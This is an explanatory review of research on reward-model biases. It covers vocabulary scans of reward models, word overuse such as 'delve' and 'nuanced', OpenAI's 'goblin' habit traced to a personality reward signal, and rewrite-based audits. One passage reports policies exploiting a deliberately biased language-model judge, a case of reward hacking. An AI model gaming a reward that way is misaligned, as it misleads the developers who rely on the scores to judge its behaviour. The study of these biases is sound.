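| | Gemma base, 2 billion parameters | Llama base, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | LOVE (4.59), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
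| Lowest | raping (−9.63), Hitler (−9.56), murderers (−9.50), nazis (−9.44), ransomware (−9.38) | .assertFalse (−11.44), homosexuals (−11.31), jihadists (−11.06), .startswith (−11.00) |

"Sonder" is an obscure word, coined in 2012, for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama-based model's are mostly code. Both models also give very low scores to some names for groups of people. "Homosexuals" has the second-lowest score in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, and the Gemma-based model scores "blacks" about as low as "killers".

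Christian and colleagues think such names appear disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected as unsafe. The low scores would then reflect a spurious correlation learned from the preference data. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't check it against the training data, which developers document poorly.

### Disagreement between reward models

The models' scores are on very different scales, with averages from −30.4 to 16.6, so Christian and colleagues compared rankings. For a human baseline, they used EloEverything, a website that asks visitors which of two items from Wikipedia they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items, made by 12,515 users. Each reward model scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

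The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. The average between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, and individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another chose the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

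"Black people" came 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The users ranked "Universe", "Water" and "Information" highest, which suggests that many of them judged importance, while the prompt asked the models about greatness. The users also saw pictures and weren't a representative sample. These differences may explain part of the gap between models and people, but not the disagreement among the models, which all scored the same items for the same prompt.

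### High scores, low scores and the wording of the question

Token scores were skewed toward high values in all ten models, with skewness ranging from 0.07, which is nearly symmetric, to 1.76. Some skew is unsurprising because few tokens in any vocabulary are sensible answers to the question.

Comparing only emotional words is more informative. Christian and colleagues took sentiment ratings from −5 to 5 from a standard word list and fitted separate lines relating score to sentiment for positive and negative words. With the "greatest" prompt, the score changed more per point of sentiment for positive words than for negative words in eight of the ten models. Moving from a pleasant word to a wonderful one therefore tends to change the reward more than moving from a terrible word to a bad one. The models also agreed slightly better with the website's users about the 100 items users ranked highest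 (τ of 0.19) than about the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08), though both figures are low.

Replacing "greatest" with "best" barely changed the scores, and nine models showed the same asymmetry. With "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should. On average, the scores were also more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this individually.

Christian and colleagues compare this with a finding that people choosing which of two holidays to take attend to their attractions, while people choosing which to cancel attend to their drawbacks. They suggest that developers who ask raters which response is better may get reward models that distinguish poorly among bad responses. That would be a problem for a developer trying to train harmful behaviour out of a policy. The scan can't confirm this, because doing so would require a second set of labels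 from raters asked to pick the worse response.

Asking for the "best" and "worst" thing ever didn't produce opposite rankings. Some tokens, including "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both, and many scored badly for both. In the small Gemma-based model, the lowest combined scores included "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians". A low score for these words is right when the question asks for the worst thing ever, but they also scored low for "best", which suggests that the model penalizes the words themselves, largely regardless of what the answer asserts. Comparing the two rankings is a simple way to find candidates for spurious cues.

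### Higher scores for frequent words

Christian and colleagues also looked at whether common English words get higher scores. They used word frequencies based on the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English. A regression on the logarithm of frequency treats each tenfold increase as an equal step. Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, so a second regression also included sentiment:

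$$\text{score}_i = a + b \log f_i + c\, s_i + e_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $s_i$ is its sentiment and $e_i$ is the residual. The slope $b$ measures how the score varies with frequency among words of equal sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive and statistically significant slope.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Frequency with sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
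| best | 10 | 2 |
| greatest | 8 | 5 |
| worst | 7 | 8 |

Confounding by sentiment would produce this pattern. For questions about the best thing, positive words score higher and are also more common, which exaggerates the effect of frequency. For questions about the worst thing, negative words score higher but are less common, which hides part of the effect. After the adjustment, the evidence for a frequency effect is fairly strong for "worst" and much weaker for "best". The scores for "best" and "greatest" are almost the same, so the difference between two models and five probably means several slopes are close to the significance threshold.

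Christian and colleagues liken the result to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suspect it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common tokens before preference training. The regression can't establish that frequency itself raises the score, because common words may also be plainer or better suited to a one-word answer, and nobody can change a word's frequency alone.

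### What a one-word answer identifies

For a prompt $x$ and two tokens $a$ and $b$, the scan gives the difference $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$, which is the effect on the reward score of substituting $a$ for $b$. This difference has a causal interpretation because the researcher chooses the answer and changes nothing else. There is no confounding or sampling error. The remaining imprecision is rounding, which leaves "murderers" and "murderous" tied at −9.50 in the small Gemma-based model.

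Ranking tokens can make a small difference in score look large. In that model, "LOVE" scores 0.125 points higher than "felicity", which gives it only a 53% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. It scores almost 14 points higher than "pathologist", one of the lowest-scoring tokens, so it is practically certain to be preferred.

These effects apply to one-token responses. In a paragraph, a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Sonder" may score high when named as the greatest thing ever and low in instructions for fixing a tap. The scan also covers many strings that a policy would almost never write, and their scores have little influence on training because the policy is only rewarded for text it produces.

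Scoring every longer answer is impossible in practice, since two tokens from Gemma's vocabulary make about 65 billion combinations. Christian and colleagues instead adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding text that defeats a model's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to find swaps that raise or lower the score. In the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring short answers it found contained "LIFE" and "LOVE" along with symbols, and scored 9.4 and 9.0, about twice the score of the best single token. Strings of code again scored lowest.

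The longer searches therefore support the general pattern in one model. But many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, so they are weak evidence of a word's effect in ordinary prose.

### Biases inherited from the base model

The 2025 scan gave a first indication that a reward model's base model matters. Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two models ranked tokens, using their base model, developer, size and RewardBench position. RewardBench position explained most of the similarity, and sharing a base model added only a little. These factors are hard to separate with ten models, because the three highest on RewardBench were all Gemma-based and had 27 billion parameters.

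Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They expanded the three prompts to 54, half positive and half negative, by varying the adjective, the ending and the request for a single word. They then compared the ranks of words from a validated psychological dictionary. Some of these words concern agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and others concern communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

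With positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed with negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

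The base models showed the same difference before becoming reward models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. They found the pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

To compare whole vocabularies, they used the idea behind DPO that a log-ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, then $\log q - \log p$ is the reward, up to scale and a constant, that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

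$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The log-ratio is 4.6 for a token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but only 1.6 for one that rises from 10% to 50%. The weighting reduces these values to 0.0002 and 0.48. For the "greatest" prompt, the highest-scoring of 85,517 shared tokens was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

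Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using the same data and settings for each base. This is an intervention on the base model, so the choice of base caused the differences between the resulting reward models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion rankings narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on a second dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. With Qwen2.5 3B, an Alibaba model, as the base, the reward model favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others remained at the largest data size.

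Two reward models from another team still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. The reward models in the table of example tokens come from the same family, so their contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" may be stronger than ordinary training would produce.

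The experiments show that the choice of base model affects the scores. They don't isolate pretraining as the cause, because the bases were instruction-tuned and differed in size, vocabulary and design. The evidence for pretraining as the cause is the matching pattern in the pretrained models' probabilities. The experiments didn't address word frequency, so the suspected link between the frequency effect and the base model remains untested.

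### Using a scan to debug a reward model

Before training a policy, a developer could scan the vocabulary for words with unexpectedly high or low scores, especially words that score badly as answers to both a question and its opposite. Scanning two versions of a reward model would show which words a change in the data had affected. Christian and colleagues compared snapshots from training this way and found that "choice" rose and "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model's ranking as training went on, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based model's.

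A scan would miss multi-token phrases, as well as words that raise the reward only in particular contexts. Any word it flags would need testing in full responses, and then against human preference or an independent measure of quality.

Another test is to train a policy with the reward model and count how often it uses the word. The penalty for drifting from the starting model could suppress a word that the reward model favours. But if the policy and the reward model share a base model, that model's bias affects training through both the policy's initial probabilities and the reward. Neither paper trained a policy with any of these reward models or used a scan to correct one, so the effect on what a policy writes is still unmeasured.

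## Testing whether raters prefer the words that language models overuse

A vocabulary scan finds words that a reward model scores highly, but only human judgements can show whether people prefer them. Juzek and Ward (2025) collected such judgements in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, researchers noticed that "delve", "intricate" and similar words had suddenly become much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward suspected that raters slightly prefer texts with such words, and that training on the raters' choices magnifies this preference. They use "learning from human feedback" for both RLHF and DPO.

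### Comparing Llama before and after further training

To find candidate words, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Base had only learned to predict text, while Instruct had received further training that included DPO. They took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and dropped those under 40 words. Both models then continued the first half of each of the remaining 9,853. GPT-4o deleted loops and stray commentary from the output, leaving 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

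Juzek and Ward grouped inflected forms, separated parts of speech and calculated how often each word occurred per million. They applied a chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if both models used the word equally often. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. The table gives some of the largest increases.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase |
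|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |

A rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in all of Base's output, so the figure for "nuanced" is very rough. One more occurrence would have roughly halved it. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct used the word in its continuations while Base didn't. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is probably there for a similar reason. The chi-square test overstates the evidence in such cases because it treats repetitions of a word within one text as independent.

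Most of the list is more convincing. Juzek and Ward collected 32 word forms from earlier research on overuse, and 28 of them are on the list. Instruct also used 813 of the 814 words significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They recorded only whether a word appeared in a 50-token stretch of each continuation, so repetition within the stretch made no difference. If $H$, $B$ and $I$ are the percentages of human, base-model and instruct-model stretches that contain a word, its score is

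$$\min(I-H,\; I-B) - \max(0,\; B-H)$$

A word found in 10% of human stretches, 12% of base stretches and 20% of instruct stretches scores 6 points, which is the 8-point rise from base to instruct minus the 2-point rise from human to base. The comparison with base models matters for a word like "suggest", which the instruct models overused by an average of 9.3 points relative to human authors. The base models already overused it by 9.6 points, so later training can't be the main reason.

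The highest-scoring words include "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial", but also "to", "these" and "this". A score in percentage points favours common words, whereas the percentage increases in the table favour rare ones. Overuse also occurs in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the languages.

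### Attributing the change to human feedback

Meta made Instruct by training Base further, so this training as a whole caused the change in vocabulary. The comparison is only observational evidence about the effect of human feedback, because Juzek and Ward couldn't vary feedback separately from the rest of the training, which included instruction tuning (training on example answers), preparation for using tools, and safety measures. They argue that feedback is the most plausible cause because none of the other changes is known to cause word overuse.

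Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, are more cautious. They applied the same score to the same six families and acknowledge that it can't separate instruction tuning from preference training. This is a serious limitation, because example answers could also teach a model to favour particular words. A comparison of overall style by Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, also measures only the combined effect of all further training. They had base models and their fully trained counterparts continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the fully trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

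A better test would be to train the same base model with and without the preference stage, keeping everything else unchanged. Juzek and Ward instead tested another part of their hypothesis, that people prefer texts with the words that models overuse.

### The experiment with human raters

Juzek and Ward had already tested this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without overused words, and found no significant overall preference (p = 0.174). Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with AI. The design also put the overused words at a disadvantage because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include them, which makes an abstract worse when a word doesn't fit the study it describes, such as "surpasses" when the study didn't surpass anything.

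In the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward let the overused words occur without requesting them. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward kept those with 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known "AI words", including "delve". The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about "delve".

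This left 8,710 variants. The researchers scored each one by adding up its words' percentage increases from the Llama comparison and dividing the total by 1,000. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring variants of each original abstract and chose the 30 pairs with the largest score differences, then replaced two pairs because the lengths didn't match. The high-scoring variants averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

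AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. The participants were 30 years old on average, and 90% came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each participant judged 20 of the pairs and five control pairs, choosing the abstract they preferred overall. The two abstracts appeared side by side in random order. The researchers excluded 187 participants, 158 of them because of attention checks hidden in the text. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

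### Size and uncertainty of the preference

Participants chose the high-scoring variant 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from an even split (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). However, their test treats the ratings as independent, even though about 135 of them compare the same two texts. If one of those texts is clearer, many of the 135 ratings will favour it for a reason unrelated to the target words.

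They also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences among pairs and participants. It estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2, but that z-value compares the preference with 0, and choosing at random would give 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of 0.524 / 33.2 = 0.016, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above chance (p-value about 0.13, 95% confidence interval 49.3% to 55.5%). There is reasonable evidence of a preference in these 30 pairs, but much weaker evidence that it would appear in other abstracts.

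When the high-scoring variant contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Together with the overall average, these percentages imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word.

This pattern fits the hypothesis poorly. "Nuanced" had the largest increase in the Llama comparison, and using it once adds 8.3 points to a variant's score, more than the average difference between the variants in a pair. If raters' preferences explained the word's rise, these pairs should have shown a strong preference for the high-scoring variant. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" apparently did. The raters whose choices trained Llama might not have reacted this way, but nobody has tested them. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

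### Target words and other differences between the texts

Because Juzek and Ward chose which texts to show raters, a consistent preference would be caused by the texts, but not necessarily by the target words. Llama wrote the two variants separately, so they can also differ in sentence structure, clarity and even what they claim about the study. The researchers matched the pairs for length and found no clear pattern of other differences when they read them, but they acknowledge that syntax or style could have influenced the choices.

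Selecting the extremes from about 170 variants per abstract could introduce such a difference. An abstract is more likely to contain "underscore" if it has a sentence about why the findings matter, and raters might like that sentence whatever verb it used.

The experiment also can't show that any single word caused the preference, because it estimates the combined effect of a weighted group of words and everything that tends to accompany them. Measuring the effect of a substitution would require editing a single abstract, for example by replacing "underscores" with "shows", and asking people to compare the two versions. Detecting a 52.4% preference with 80% power would take about 3,400 independent ratings, and the effect of one word may well be smaller.

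### From a slight preference to heavy use

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.1 points. Training can nevertheless turn this into a large change in behaviour. The relationship between reward and policy that DPO uses implies that, for the policy that maximises the penalised reward,

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

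If $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the preferred response about 2.6 times more likely relative to the other. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the factor is about 120. This makes the hypothesis plausible, because a preference too slight to notice in a few hundred comparisons could still produce obvious overuse. But real training doesn't exactly reach the optimum that the calculation assumes, and the calculation doesn't establish that this happened in Llama. Juzek and Ward cite a similar finding for formatting, where small preferences for features such as bold text and emoji had large effects on models.

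### Differences between raters and users

If raters prefer these words, a model that overuses them has learned its raters' preferences. Juzek and Ward point out that the model's users may have different preferences. Raters tend to be young and often live in the Global South, while most complaints about words such as "delve" have come from the Global North.

Juzek and Ward consider several reasons why raters might favour these words. One is dialect, but in their 2024 study they searched samples of different national varieties of English and found no evidence that the words were especially common in any of them. Another is age, since most of the words were already becoming more common before language models arrived, and young people may have been leading the change. The task could also be responsible, if raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. In that case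 the experiment may have understated the effect, because it excluded many participants who read too fast or failed the attention checks.

Suppose raters prefer responses with "underscore" 52.4% of the time, while users prefer them only 45% of the time. A reward model that matched the raters perfectly would add 0.1 points for the word, whereas one fitted to users would subtract 0.2. Training with the raters' model would make responses worse for users. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of the raters' preference more precise. A developer who checked the reward model against those raters would find no error, so the check has to use judgements from the intended users.

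Raters and users could disagree in this way even if they were the same people. A rater may like "nuanced" the first time but tire of it after reading it in every answer, and ratings of single responses can't capture that change.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with human judgements of jargon. In a sample of the preference data used to train four reward models, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then used a language model to add jargon to responses and collected new human judgements. On these pairs, the reward models' rankings differed from the majority's judgement more than half the time. The models may have exaggerated a slight preference in the data, or the new judges may have had different tastes from the original raters.

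Juzek and Ward's experiment had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it doesn't measure how their word preferences differ from those of paid raters. They suggest recruiting more varied raters or rebalancing the preference data, but they didn't train a model to test either remedy. They also leave open whether developers should intervene at all, because that depends on whose word preferences a model ought to reflect.

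## Tracing ChatGPT's goblin habit to one reward signal

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT had begun to overuse "goblin" and "gremlin", using the scores that the model's outputs received during training. Researchers outside a company can compare a finished model with its base, but usually only the developer can see these scores.

### From a verbal tic to the Nerdy personality

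After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the published account lacks absolute rates and confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how noticeable the change was.

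The habit became obvious with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A second internal analysis found that such language was especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Selecting it added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that described the model as a playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

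Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. All other responses, 97.5% of the total, therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

An average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response elsewhere. (Because the 2.5% is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 76 to 80.) OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

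The concentration alone doesn't show that training caused the habit, because the prompt asks for playful language and people who want a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Growth from one model to the next is harder to explain that way. PC Gamer's *where the goblins came from* reports that mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a factor of about 40. OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit.

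### Comparing outputs on the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

That percentage is the share of datasets with a positive difference, so it doesn't show how large the difference was in any of them. OpenAI doesn't state the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If 21 independent datasets were each equally likely to show a positive or negative difference, 16 or more would be positive only 1.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation unless the datasets overlap heavily. User traffic had also already pointed to Nerdy, which makes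 the result less likely to be a lucky find from searching many reward signals.

It is unclear what produced the scores, which could have come from a reward model trained on human comparisons or from a language model applying written criteria. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the playful responses highly, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any. The audit is therefore not evidence that raters like the word "goblin". Juzek and Ward tested for that kind of preference with other words.

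Matching outputs by task removes one source of confounding. Requests for fantasy stories will produce more goblins than questions about tax, and the stories may also score higher for playfulness.

Two answers to the same tax question can still differ in style. Suppose half of the outputs for a task are playful and score 8, the other half are plain and score 4, and the word "goblin" doesn't affect the score. The word appears in 20% of the playful outputs and 2% of the plain ones. Outputs with the word are then 91% playful and average 7.6, while those without it are 45% playful and average 5.8. The audit would still find an uplift of 1.8 points for the word.

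Training on this reward would still make "goblin" more common, raising it from 11% of outputs at the start to 20% if training made every output playful. So OpenAI can be right that the Nerdy reward caused the habit even if replacing "goblin" in a finished response wouldn't change the score.

If training raises the share of playful outputs from $q$ to 1 and changes nothing else, a word that is more common in playful text can become at most $1/q$ times as frequent. This shift alone could explain a fortyfold rise only if at most one in 40 Nerdy responses was playful under GPT-5.2, which is hard to believe when the prompt asks for playfulness. If PC Gamer's figure measures mentions per response, something else must have contributed. The creature words may have earned reward themselves, training may have favoured a particular kind of playfulness, or later training on the model's own outputs may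 have multiplied the effect.

A bias toward certain words can be enough to distort training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained with a language-model judge that was deliberately given such a bias. On both datasets, the biased reward kept rising while a clean reward fell or levelled off. Some of the models that exploited a bias scored almost as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test. The goblin habit likewise didn't lower scores on any of OpenAI's evaluations.

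### How the word spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet the words also became more common in responses written without that prompt. To find out whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rates had started at 78 and 1 per 10,000 responses, a tripling would have taken them to 234 and 3.

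Equal proportions are what one would expect if training had made the same internal change under both prompts. A language model derives its token probabilities from the numbers it outputs, called logits. Adding $\delta$ to one token's logit changes its probability from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}} \approx p\,e^{\delta} \quad \text{for a rare token}$$

An increase of 1.1 triples a rare word's probability in any condition, so the word gains far more mentions in the condition where it was already more common.

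OpenAI concluded that the broader habit came from Nerdy training. The parallel rise is good evidence for this but doesn't rule out another influence on both conditions. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in two small open models. The researchers fine-tuned each model under a single system prompt, on responses that all mentioned goblins, then tested it under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Alibaba's Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely confined to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9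 percentage points higher than under the others.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience, but the result depended on the model's earlier training. Across three training prompts, the average mention rate was 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a model that had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. Its rate under other prompts rose from 46.4% before the second round of training to 68.0% afterwards. Once the model had the habit by default, training it under one prompt strengthened it under the others too. ChatGPT may have been in a similar position, since it was already mentioning goblins more often after GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues taught the word with examples, while OpenAI's model learned it from rewards.

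The word can also spread when developers use some of the model's rollouts, the responses it writes during reinforcement learning, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the loop OpenAI describes, the reward encourages a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word, the word appears in more rollouts, and fine-tuning on those rollouts makes the next model more likely to write it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, so "goblin" can become more common without being rewarded again. If the example lacks the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use the word in ordinary conversation.

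### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the traffic figures, total mentions would have dropped by about 66% even without any change to the model, if Nerdy users had switched to responses with the ordinary rate of mentions.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A search of its supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The contaminated examples are a plausible reason the habit persisted, but OpenAI doesn't report how much they contributed. Measuring that would require fine-tuning the same model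 with and without them.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. In a small informal test, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, five GPT models each had to give a single word ten times. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. With the Codex prompt, none did. The instruction seems to work on such questions, but the test is a poor measure of the habit, because GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" even without the prompt, though it had the habit in ordinary prose. The instruction also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

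For later training, OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. It expects these changes to make stray mentions of goblins less likely, but it does not report how often a model trained from the start without the signal mentions them.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine a habit to the system prompt used in training. While training under that prompt, they penalised the model for changing its responses when it had no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt, goblin mentions elsewhere fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use this penalty to keep a playful personality from affecting other conversations, but it wouldn't correct a reward that scores goblin mentions too highly within that personality.

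### Replacing only the creature word

OpenAI's audit does not establish whether the creature words themselves raised the score. One could test this by replacing only the creature word in outputs that contain one, then rescoring each text with the same reward signal. This measures the substitution effect and requires no further training of the policy.

The replacement determines what the test can detect. Changing "Ovens are filthy little goblins" to "Ovens are filthy little dragons" keeps the metaphor and the creature, while changing it to "Ovens are filthy little dustbins" keeps only the metaphor. Changing it to "Ovens get very dirty" removes both. The table lists a suggested repair for each pattern of results.

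| Result | Likely source of the higher score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls with "dragons" | The word "goblin" itself | Correct the score for that word and keep the rest of the signal |
| The score holds with "dragons" and falls with "dustbins" | Creature metaphors in general | Correct the score for the whole category, since the policy could replace goblins with trolls |
| The score holds with "dustbins" and falls with the plain sentence | Playful metaphor, which the signal was meant to reward | Keep the signal, discourage repetition across responses and confine the style to its own prompt |
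| The score holds after every edit | Something else in the response | Leave the word's score alone and look for the other feature |

The raccoons and ogres in GPT-5.5's training data are consistent with a reward for creature metaphors in general, or with a reward for playful metaphors if the model tended to build those around creatures. Bogdanovici expects a model that could no longer mention goblins to develop another stylistic marker. That is likely if the reward is for the style, but much less likely if it is for the word "goblin" alone.

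Replacing "goblins" with "dustbins" may lower the score because the text no longer makes sense, for example when the next sentence describes the goblin hoarding crumbs. As a control, replacing other nouns in the same responses would show how much the score falls after any awkward edit. Replacing "dustbins" with "goblins" in outputs that never had a creature would show whether the word also raises the score in text that the policy didn't write around it.

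OpenAI removed the whole reward signal, so that signal can no longer reward goblins, whichever row of the table applies. The company had already retired the personality the signal was meant to encourage, so it had little reason to keep any part of the signal. A developer who wanted to keep a playful mode would need to run the test before deciding what to change.

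## Measuring how a reward changes when a response is rewritten

Some properties that a reward model may favour, such as length or a positive tone, are spread across a whole response, so replacing one word doesn't remove them. Reber and colleagues measure the effects of such properties by having a language model rewrite the response. The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) estimates a substitution effect on the reward score for an attribute of the text instead of a token.

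### Why averages and single rewrites mislead

The simplest audit splits a dataset into responses with and without an attribute and takes the difference between their average rewards. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. It is confounded in the same way as the win rates for "certainly", and collecting more data does not fix this.

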